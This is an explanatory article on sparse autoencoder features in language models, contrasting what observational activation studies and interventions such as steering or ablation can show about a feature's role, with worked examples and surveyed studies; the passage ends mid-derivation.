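# Observing and intervening on sparse autoencoder features: what each kind of study can show

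## Sparse autoencoder features and two ways of studying them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another neural network, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active almost only on Arabic script, and another only on DNA sequences.

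Researchers study features in two ways. In an observational study, they run the model unaltered and record when a feature is active and what the model writes. In an intervention, they change the feature's activation partway through a run and compare the output with that of the same run without the change. Researchers use the two methods to answer different questions, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

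### From neurons to features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector $x$. In a layer of neurons, each number is the output of one neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a deliberately tiny language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, so $x$ has 512 entries.

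Reading $x$ one neuron at a time often works poorly, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in that tiny model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each thing with its own combination of neurons, and any one neuron is part of many combinations. Superposition depends on the things being rare. A passage is seldom both Korean and an HTTP request, for example, so the overlap does little harm.

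If that is right, the vector for a given token should be roughly a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, and the task is to find the stock. An SAE does this with an encoder and a decoder. In nearly the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, they are

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

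Here $x$ has $n$ entries and $z$ has $m$, with $m$ much larger than $n$. The function $f$ is typically a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's decoder direction, $d_i$, so the second equation can be written as $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where the sum adds up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation.

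Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small over a great many activation vectors (8 billion of them, for Bricken and colleagues):

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation and is scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty matters because there are more directions than entries in $x$, so $x$ can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, and the reconstruction error alone doesn't favour sums with few terms. Decoder directions normally have a fixed length, as in the standard design that *SAEBench* (2025) describes. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match.

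He and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, used a variant whose penalty counts the active features instead of adding up their activations. They also gave each feature a learned threshold below which its activation is zero. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. He and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same model, and Bricken and colleagues used sizes from 512 to 131,072.

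Training gives a feature some weights and a direction, but no name. A person or a separate language model later writes a label, a short description of the feature, usually after looking at the texts on which it is most active.

The training objective includes $x$, $\hat{x}$ and the activations, but not the text the model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that a feature could therefore, in principle, reflect a pattern in the training text and have no relevance to how the network works. They also pointed out that, because training does not use a feature's effects, a later test of those effects is a fair check on the feature.

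Researchers also disagree on whether SAE features are the model's own units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. In October 2026, Cammarata proposed as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly legible as they are, and that researchers, including himself, had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

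### One feature in one sentence

As an invented example, suppose that the activation vectors have only three entries. One feature of the SAE has encoder weights (1.0, 0.5, 0), an encoder bias of −0.5 and a decoder direction of (0.8, 0.6, 0). The model processes the sentence "The ferry left the harbour".

| Token | Activation vector $x$ | Weighted sum plus bias | Activation of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
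| The | (0.2, 0.1, 0.9) | −0.25 | 0 |
| ferry | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| left | (0.3, 0.2, −0.4) | −0.1 | 0 |
| the | (0.3, 0.0, 0.7) | −0.2 | 0 |
| harbour | (0.9, 0.6, 1.0) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On "ferry" the feature adds 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) = (1.6, 1.2, 0) to the reconstruction. If one other feature is active there, at 0.5 with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), and the decoder bias is zero, the reconstruction is (1.9, 1.2, 0.4). The true vector $x$ is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), so the squared error is 0.06. Real SAEs also leave some of $x$ unexplained. The activations add up to 2.5, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.25 and the total loss on this token is 0.31.

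Anyone who saw the same pattern over a few thousand sentences would label this feature "boats", which would be a reasonable summary of the last column. But the table doesn't show what the model's later layers do with that 2.0. They might use it to predict "harbour", or for something unrelated to boats, or hardly at all.

### Two causal questions and a weaker one

So there are two causal questions to ask about the boats feature, one on each side of it.

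To find out what in the input makes the feature fire, a researcher can replace "ferry" with "lorry", run the model again and see whether the feature's activation drops from 2.0. Although this is an experiment on the text, the model runs unaltered, so the result still counts here as observational evidence about the feature.

To test how the feature's firing affects the output, a researcher keeps "ferry" in the sentence, holds the feature at zero, and checks whether the model still predicts "harbour" after "The ferry left the". Rewording the sentence cannot replace this test, because a new word changes much else inside the model along with the feature.

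Researchers have often answered only the weaker question of what the feature's activation predicts. For example, if the boats feature is active in a passage, how likely is the model to mention a harbour soon after? The feature can predict the output without causing it, as long as the two tend to occur together.

Bricken and colleagues studied both what causes a feature to activate and how it affects the model's output, and wanted the two answers to agree. Their main example was a feature for Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. When they set the feature to zero during a run, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic-script tokens that followed, which is consistent with what activated it. This was a favourable case, partly because they chose a feature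 that was easy to analyse. Their model also had only one layer, so a feature's effect on the output was roughly proportional to its activation, which is not guaranteed in deeper models.

Observing and intervening can also give different answers. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguished information that a model *encodes* from information that it *uses*. They examined single neurons, not SAE features, in the language model GPT-2 XL, for which GPT-4 had written explanations such as "years". To test encoding, they checked whether a neuron was active on the strings that fitted its explanation and on no others. To test use, they gave the model a task that depends on the concept, such as completing "The year after Y is", and replaced the neuron's value with the one it takes for a different year. If the model uses the neuron's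 information about the year, its answer should change accordingly.

The explanations were mediocre descriptions of when the neurons were active, even for 300 neurons drawn from those with the best-scoring explanations. The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered half of the strings on which the neurons were active. On the second test, Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts to the output. This may be partly because single neurons are the wrong unit, since a concept spread over many neurons will survive a change to one of them.

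That explanation is weaker for SAE features, which are meant to gather a concept into one place, but the same split appears. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes. The input score measures how well those tokens match the text on which the feature is active, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on the model's output. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's activations, and it worked much better with features that had high output scores. Features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

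### Seeing and doing

Statisticians have a notation for this difference. Let $Z$ be a feature's activation and $Y$ some aspect of the output. Then $P(Y \mid Z = z)$ is the probability of $Y$ among the cases where $Z$ happened to be $z$. The expression $P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$, which uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator, is the probability of $Y$ when someone *sets* $Z$ to $z$.

The standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey (1969), is a barometer and a storm. When air pressure falls, the mercury in the barometer drops, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. In an invented record of 100 days, the mercury is low on 20 days, and a storm follows on 16 of them. There are 4 storms on the other 80 days. $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$ is therefore 16/20, or 0.8, so a low reading predicts storms well. If someone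 forced the mercury down every morning with a pump, the weather would not change. There would still be 20 storms in 100 days, so $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low}))$ is 0.2.

Air pressure is a confound here, a third factor that makes the other two vary together. If $C$ stands for everything that influences both $Z$ and $Y$, the two quantities are

$$P(Y \mid Z = z) = \sum_c P(Y \mid z, c)\,P(c \mid z)$$

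$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid z, c)\,P(c)$$

The two sums differ only in the last factor. The first gives extra weight to low-pressure days, because seeing a low barometer reading is evidence about the pressure. Forcing the barometer down provides no such evidence, so the second sum weights days by how often they normally occur.

The boats feature could be like a barometer, which changes before a storm but doesn't cause it. The word "ferry" activates the feature, but it also affects the output through other features and through the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The feature and the prediction "harbour" would then rise and fall together even if the feature contributed nothing to the prediction. To find out whether it contributes, someone has to set $Z$ independently of the word. Philosophers call this an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of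 Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines it as "an appropriately exogenous causal process", meaning one that acts on $Z$ from outside the system's usual workings.

Language models are unusually easy to intervene on. Anyone who has a model's weights can set a feature's activation to any value and rerun the same sentence, whereas a meteorologist cannot set the air pressure over a county. When using the do-notation, the researcher still has to choose details such as which tokens to edit, what value to set, and what to measure as $Y$. Different choices define different effects, and the same feature may have a large effect under one set of choices and a negligible effect under another.

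### Found by observation, used by intervention

Researchers usually rank thousands of features by how closely their activation is associated with some behaviour, pick from the top of the list, and then amplify or remove those features to change the behaviour. As Guo, Li and Chen (2026) write in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional". The dispute is over how far the observational ranking justifies using the selected features to intervene.

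Some work more or less assumes that what a feature responds to shows what it causes. *Follow the Features* (2026), for example, describes SAE features that earlier studies had matched to concepts as demonstrating "semantic causality". Choosing features by their activations can indeed identify ones that steer a model. He et al. looked for features that were often and strongly active on the tokens of a sample refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot assist..."), and report that features chosen in this way could steer Qwen3 models towards refusing requests.

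Others hold that causal claims require an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) holds that activation evidence alone does not establish that a feature contributes anything causally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) extends this rule to artificial test cases where the true features are known, and treats even a perfect match between a learned direction and a true one as a correlational finding. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) objects on practical grounds that the features with the top statistical scores are not the best set to steer with. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It tries to predict, from measurements on the SAE before any steering, which features will steer reliably and with little collateral change.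 Whether observation can predict this is an empirical question, and a correlation could be useful for forecasting without proving a cause.

Guo and colleagues give an example in which an observational ranking of features did not match their effects on the model's output. Google's Gemma-2-9B model, given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish". An observational method selected 39 features for the task and ranked them. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd-ranked feature to zero raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The first edit had little effect even though it changed the model's activations far more than the second. Guo and colleagues picked this case after their main analysis, using a rule that required a contrast of this kind, so it does not show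 how often the ranking fails.

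## What recorded activations show, and how they mislead

Ranking features, as in the Turkish example, is one of several ways to study them without altering the model. The simplest is to read the texts on which a feature is most active. A researcher runs the model over a large corpus, records the feature's activation on every token, sorts the results and reads the top ten or twenty passages. For the boats feature, most of these passages would be about things like ferries and harbours.

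The passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to look more consistent than the rest. For example, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was less closely tied to Arabic script at low activations. Someone who reads only the top ten passages would miss this.

### Automatic labels and their scores

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to read by hand, so researchers usually leave the labelling to a language model. To check a label, a language model acting as judge then predicts from the label alone whether the feature is active on passages it hasn't seen. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score that SAEBench uses as

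$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active on passage $m$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction, and the bracket is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of correct predictions.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the neurons of a language model designed so that few of them are active at once. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to sort 20 new passages, 10 that activated the neuron and 10 that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for the neurons of a small ordinary model and 0.866 for those of the sparse model, or about 17 correct out of 20.

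A score like that is less impressive than it sounds, because the feature is active in half of the test passages. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of active passages and 90% of silent ones, for a feature that is active in one passage in 1,000. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 active ones and wrongly flag 99,900 silent ones. The feature would be active in fewer than 1% of the flagged passages.

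A label can also be too broad and still score well. If the silent passages are chosen at random, "vehicles" will score almost as well as "boats", since few of those passages will mention any vehicle. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised the original scoring method for a bias towards recall, favouring labels that cover the active passages over labels that exclude the silent ones.

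Scores also depend on how the researcher runs the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the evaluation corpus, the sample of example passages, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. These choices explained more of the variation in scores than differences between SAEs, so comparing scores from different studies is risky.

### Ranking features by a contrast

Researchers who start from a behaviour need a way to find the features that go with it. The common method is to collect two sets of texts, one with the behaviour and one without, and compare each feature's mean activation in the two. Many researchers then divide the difference by the spread of the activations, which gives a statistic called Cohen's $d$:

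$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{A} - \bar{a}_i^{B}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{A}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{B}$ are feature $i$'s mean activations in the two sets. For sets of equal size, $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the square root of the average of the two variances.

In this invented example, a researcher looking for features related to sea travel takes four passages about voyages and four about journeys by land. The table gives the highest activation of each of three features on each passage.

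| Feature | Sea passages | Land passages | Difference in means | Pooled spread | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boats | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| Lighthouses | 0, 12, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 4.24 | 0.7 |
| Dates | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4.0 | 0.58 | 6.9 |

The lighthouse feature ranks above the boats feature by difference in means because of a single passage. Dividing the difference by the spread corrects that. But the dates feature ranks first by both measures, because the sea passages all came from ships' logs, where every entry opens with a date, and the land passages came from novels. The date is a confound, and no other formula applied to the same activations could reveal it. The researcher would have to add land passages with dates, or sea passages without them.

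A probe works in the other direction, by predicting from the activations which set a text belongs to. Probes often use many features or the whole activation vector, but a single feature can serve as one. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". If a feature was active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens, the probe predicted the tag. They scored each pairing of feature and tag with a version of the F1 score:

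$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$ counts the posts that the probe tagged correctly, $FP$ those it tagged wrongly and $FN$ those it missed. The weight $w$ adjusts for how common the tag is, so that scores for different tags are comparable. $\pi$ is the tag's actual frequency and $\pi_0$ is a reference frequency, which they set at one in 1,000. For a tag on 5% of posts, each false positive counts about 53 times. The weighting also deals with the problem of balanced test sets, because a feature that often fires on untagged posts scores badly. It doesn't correct for confounds, so a probe for sea travel fitted to the eight passages above could still rely entirely on dates.

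### One neuron, three meanings

Top-activating texts had misled researchers before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs in the Quora collection, sentences that began with a date and described an event in Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, and descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases in novels.

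To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was a random draw or a list of top examples. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. There is no particular reason to expect the model to use the random directions. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The samples were small (25 neurons, 33 random directions and 29 random sets), but the gap between 14% and 80% is large.

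Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be near each other and to have something in common. Each collection also fills its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one are unrelated to the furthest in another. Some patterns carried over between collections. The frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily along a given neuron for 23% to 30% of the word–neuron pairs checked in each collection alone, and for 7.4% in the novels and question-answering passages together.

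Each of the three readings of neuron 221 fairly described its top sentences in one collection, but it would have been a mistake to treat any of them as the neuron's general meaning. SAE features should be less likely than neurons to produce different readings in different collections, since researchers train SAEs to separate unrelated things. The result for random directions is harder to dismiss, because it means that a clear pattern in a direction's top texts is weak evidence that the direction is special.

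### Good labels for an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. If a high labelling score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly.

They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

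- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's input vector.

Heap and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 label 100 features from each SAE, then tested it with a method called fuzzing. The model was given passages with some tokens marked and had to use the label to decide whether those were the tokens on which the feature was active. For the largest model studied, the score curves of the trained and randomised versions overlap, and the control is near chance. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier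 finding that labelling scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

The likely reason is that a random network still receives language. The token "Stark" has the same input vector each time it occurs, and random layers scramble this vector fairly consistently, so an SAE can still find a direction for the token. In the control, a token has a new vector each time, so the SAE has no consistent direction to find. One feature from a fully randomised model was most active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. This shows that a label can make a very simple feature seem sophisticated.

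Heap and colleagues also found a measurement that did distinguish the trained models from the randomised ones. For each feature, they took the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ in its top texts, and computed the entropy, $-\sum_t p_t \log p_t$. The entropy is zero for a feature active only on "Stark", and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activity well. So the trained models did contain more abstract features, but the average labelling score didn't show this.

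*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) likewise found high labelling scores for an SAE trained on a randomised GPT-2. But when the researchers trained several SAEs on that model from different random starting points, the same features did not reappear. They propose checking whether features reappear as a second test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead kept the trained language model and fixed part of the SAE, such as all its decoder directions, at random values. The rest of the SAE adapted, and its features scored about as well on labelling as those of a fully trained SAE.

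The labels can still be accurate. A feature labelled "Stark" is active on "Stark", and a good score is evidence that someone with the label could predict when the feature is active. But the score is poor evidence that the model learned the feature in training, and no evidence that later layers use it. A randomised model has no useful behaviour for a feature to contribute to.

### Experiments on the text

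A researcher who suspects a confound can test for it by editing the texts. One method is to use a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in a single respect, like the ferry and lorry sentences earlier. Another is to take texts where the feature is normally inactive and insert words that might activate it. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions is one of several ways to screen features for artefacts of the question format. If a feature seems to track the correct answer but keeps activating on option B after the correct answer moves to C, it tracks the letter or the position.

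Editing the text $T$ and recording a feature's activation $Z$ is a proper experiment. The researcher sets the text, so a change in the activation is an effect of the edit, and the result estimates $P(Z \mid do(T = t))$. This kind of experiment doesn't measure the activation's effect on the output, $P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$, so a feature could pass every such test and still have no influence on what the model writes.

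Editing is also limited because it can produce strange text. A passage with three stray words at the front is unlike most of the model's training text, and some of the feature's response may be due to how unusual the passage is.

### Features that were supposed to track reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most extensive use of such edits on SAE features. Several earlier studies had ranked features by how much more active they were on written-out reasoning than on other text, and called the top ones reasoning features. But words like "Wait" and "Let" are also more common in written-out reasoning, so a feature for one of those words would rank high.

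Ma and colleagues began by repeating the ranking. They took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of worked reasoning, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, and compared them with 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They recorded each feature's highest activation on each text, computed Cohen's $d$, and kept the 100 features with the highest values. They did 14 main runs, covering both collections for each of seven combinations of model and layer. The models were two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

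For each feature on the list, they then found the single tokens and the two- or three-token sequences that activated it most on average. They inserted these into the ordinary web texts in several ways, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, replacing random words with them, or adding them along with the words that usually precede them. They then compared the feature's activation on the same texts with and without the insertion, again using Cohen's $d$. In the simplest version, they might put "Wait", "But" and "Let" in front of a passage about gardening, which should hardly affect a feature that tracks reasoning.

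The table shows total counts across the 14 runs. A feature can appear more than once because it may rank highly for both collections.

| Effect of inserting the tokens | Range of $d$ | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 364 | 26% |

In individual runs, between 45% and 90% of the features responded at least slightly. Ma and colleagues classed each feature by its strongest result over all the ways of inserting tokens, which raises these percentages. Because $d$ measures an effect relative to the spread of activations in this comparison, a feature with a large $d$ may still have been much less active than on real reasoning. Results also varied between models. In additional runs on Gemma-2-2B, only 1 or 2 features in 100 showed a large effect,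 and for one of the two collections 57 showed a negligible one.

Inserting tokens tests whether certain words are enough to activate a feature, but a feature could respond to both "Wait" and reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore added a harder test for 248 of the features on which insertion had a negligible effect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro examined each feature's top texts and proposed what the feature might be detecting. Gemini then wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased the feature's top reasoning texts to stop it from activating. A text without reasoning counted if the activation exceeded half of the highest value on the original reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that value. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three of each.

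None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", wherever those phrases occurred. Another 117 features from other models did not qualify either.

The result of zero out of 248 is partly due to how strict the test was. To pass, a single feature had to fire on reasoning in any wording and not fire on any other text Gemini could devise in ten rounds. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the pass rate for features that track some other abstract property. The original ranking also compared worked mathematics with web text, which differ in subject and style as well as in reasoning. A closer comparison might have ranked better candidates at the top. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by such rankings. The model might still represent reasoning across many features,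 or in features that mix it with particular words.

They also offer a reason why SAEs would tend to favour the words. Suppose that the activation vector on reasoning text has two parts, a cue such as "Wait" that always lies along one direction, and the reasoning itself, which varies from case to case and so spreads over many. If all these directions are perpendicular and already in the dictionary, the best activation for each one under the SAE's loss has a simple form. With $c_i$ as the length of the vector along direction $i$,

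$$z_i = \text{sign}(c_i)\,\max\!\left(|c_i| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right)$$

The sparsity penalty shortens every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any shorter than that. If $\lambda = 0.4$, a cue of length 1 is shortened to 0.8. If the reasoning part is also about 1 long but spread randomly over 100 directions, each of its components is typically about 0.1. Nearly all of them fall below the cut-off of 0.2, and only about 1% of the reasoning part's squared length remains. This idealised calculation leaves out how SAEs actually train, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments.

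They also ran one small intervention on Gemma-3-12B, steering with each of the three top-ranked features in turn by adding its decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum activation. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two drops are large, although the paper describes the changes as minimal or for the worse. Those two scores are also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the model often failed to produce a usable answer. The only comparison was with the unsteered model, and adding a random direction of the same size might have lowered accuracy as much. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the features contribute to reasoning at their normal strength.

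*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) later reached a similar division of features by a different method. It used gradients to estimate how strongly each earlier token influences a feature's activation, then took the entropy of those influences. The entropy is 0 bits if the activation depends on one token and 7 bits if it depends equally on 128. In pairs of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature, as classed by a test like Ma and colleagues', the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy 73% to 84% of the time. Features that responded more to inserted tokens also tended to have lower entropy, with a rank correlation of −0.46. The measure is useful for screening features because it needs neither contrasting datasets nor a language model as judge.

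Researchers disagree about whether steering can establish what a feature represents. Jørgensen and Hansen cite the BERT illusion as a reason to check labels by steering, and suggest that successful steering would confirm a feature's true label. Lin and colleagues object that if steering makes a model backtrack more often, the feature might represent uncertainty, or it might just make the word "Wait" more likely. The objection seems right, because steering shows how pushing along a feature's direction changes the output, and two features that respond to quite different things in the input can change the output in the same way.

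### A personality score in the prompt

A feature's activation can also closely track a number in the prompt even though the feature doesn't control what the number is meant to control. A developer described such a case in a 2026 forum post, after fine-tuning Google's Gemma 4 E4B on conversations whose system prompts scored five personality traits from 0 to 1, such as 0.90 for neuroticism. When the developer varied one score across ten values, some features' activations correlated with it at up to about 0.9, and the developer at first took these features for the model's internal controls for personality.

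On inspection, the features looked like ones for numerals, quantities and measurements, and steering with them produced little or no reliable change in personality. Steering with a direction the developer built by contrasting anxious with calm prompts did change it. None of the number-related features were among the 32 SAE features that contributed most to this direction.

The features seem to register the number in the prompt and have little to do with the personality, but another of the developer's results makes this less certain. Over 90 responses, the neuroticism score in the prompt was almost uncorrelated with the neuroticism of the writing (−0.015). If the number hardly influenced the model, even a feature that faithfully passed it on would have had little effect. This is also one informal study, mainly of one fine-tuned model. A rough check on a second model compared only the directions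 convincingly. For refusals, the features that detected harmful requests overlapped substantially with those that made up an effective steering direction.

### Detection and description

The tests above don't rule out using these features to detect reasoning text. In Ma and colleagues' main runs, the top 100 features had an average $d$ between 0.675 and 1.043, so their activations differ between worked reasoning and web text. Each feature alone is only a modest detector. In a run that ranked features by how often they were more active on a random reasoning text than on a random web text, the top 100 averaged 67%, where chance is about 50%. Someone who only wants to sort texts like these can use a feature whether it responds to reasoning or to the phrase "Let's break down".

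A detector built on an SAE may not depend on the SAE's features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect whether a model had gone through supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). The shift was about 16 standard deviations larger than the variation between repeated training runs. When the researchers replaced the SAE's directions with random ones that were active just as rarely, the result was equally strong (−16.4, against −15.9 for the real SAE). They concluded that the detector works, but that its success is not evidence about the SAE's features.

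Descriptions also remain useful for the kind of text on which someone has tested them. A researcher can check "fires on 'Let's break down' in worked solutions" on new solutions and then rely on it. The description may fail on terse proofs or transcripts of speech, which is why Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. For the boats feature, that would mean checking shipping forecasts and insurance claims as well as novels before trusting the label on those texts.

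## Why similar features need not have similar effects

Similarity often fails to predict a feature's function, because the usual measures of similarity leave out what the rest of the model does with the feature. Researchers tend to assume that a feature has the same function as something similar they already understand, such as a known direction in an artificial model or a feature from another SAE. They also tend to assume that a feature active on two different texts has the same function in both.

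### Four ways to measure similarity

The simplest measure is the correlation between two features' activations over the same tokens. With $a_t$ and $b_t$ as the activations on token $t$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}$$

If a second feature always has twice the activation of the boats feature, $r$ is 1. The formula for $r$ doesn't include decoder directions, so the two features could add quite different vectors to the reconstruction. $r$ also depends on the corpus. In a collection of novels where every ferry sails in fog, features for boats and fog would correlate.

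Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union, compares the sets of features active in two conditions, $A$ and $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If nine features are active on a passage about ferries and seven on a passage about lorries, with four active on both, then 12 different features are active in all and the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. This measure doesn't take into account how active each feature is, and it gives a feature for commas the same weight as one for boats.

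Cosine similarity compares two decoder directions, and is a common test of whether two SAEs have found the same feature:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Comparing features by their decoder directions ignores the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Both directions must also be in the same space, so this method cannot compare features from two models whose activation vectors have different lengths.

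Other measures compare whole layers. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes a table for each network of the dot products $h_a \cdot h_b$ between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs $a$ and $b$, then correlates the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) first subtracts the averages, then takes the cosine between the tables as if each were one long vector. Since the rows and columns of each table are inputs rather than neurons, the two networks can differ in size. But neither measure picks out individual features, and neither includes the weights that the next layer applies to the activations.

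### A cosine of 0.92

Suppose one feature has the decoder direction (1, 0) and another has (0.92, 0.39). Both have a length of about 1, and their cosine is 0.92. A later component, such as a neuron, multiplies its input by its weights, which here are (0.39, −0.92). Its response to the first direction is 1 × 0.39 + 0 × (−0.92) = 0.39. Its response to the second is 0.92 × 0.39 + 0.39 × (−0.92) = 0, so the second feature has no effect on this component.

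The cosine does limit how far the two responses can differ. For directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1 with cosine $c$, and a component with weights $w$,

$$|w \cdot u - w \cdot v| \le \|w\|\sqrt{2 - 2c}$$

At a cosine of 0.92 the limit is 0.4 times the length of $w$, which the example nearly reaches. At 0.99 the limit is 0.14 times that length, and at 0.7 it is 0.77 times. So a cosine very close to 1 tightly limits how much the immediate effects can differ, though the model's later layers can amplify a small difference. Features with a low cosine can still share an effect. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but a component with weights (0.7, 0.7) responds equally to both.

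Whole layers have the same problem. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, whose output is $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

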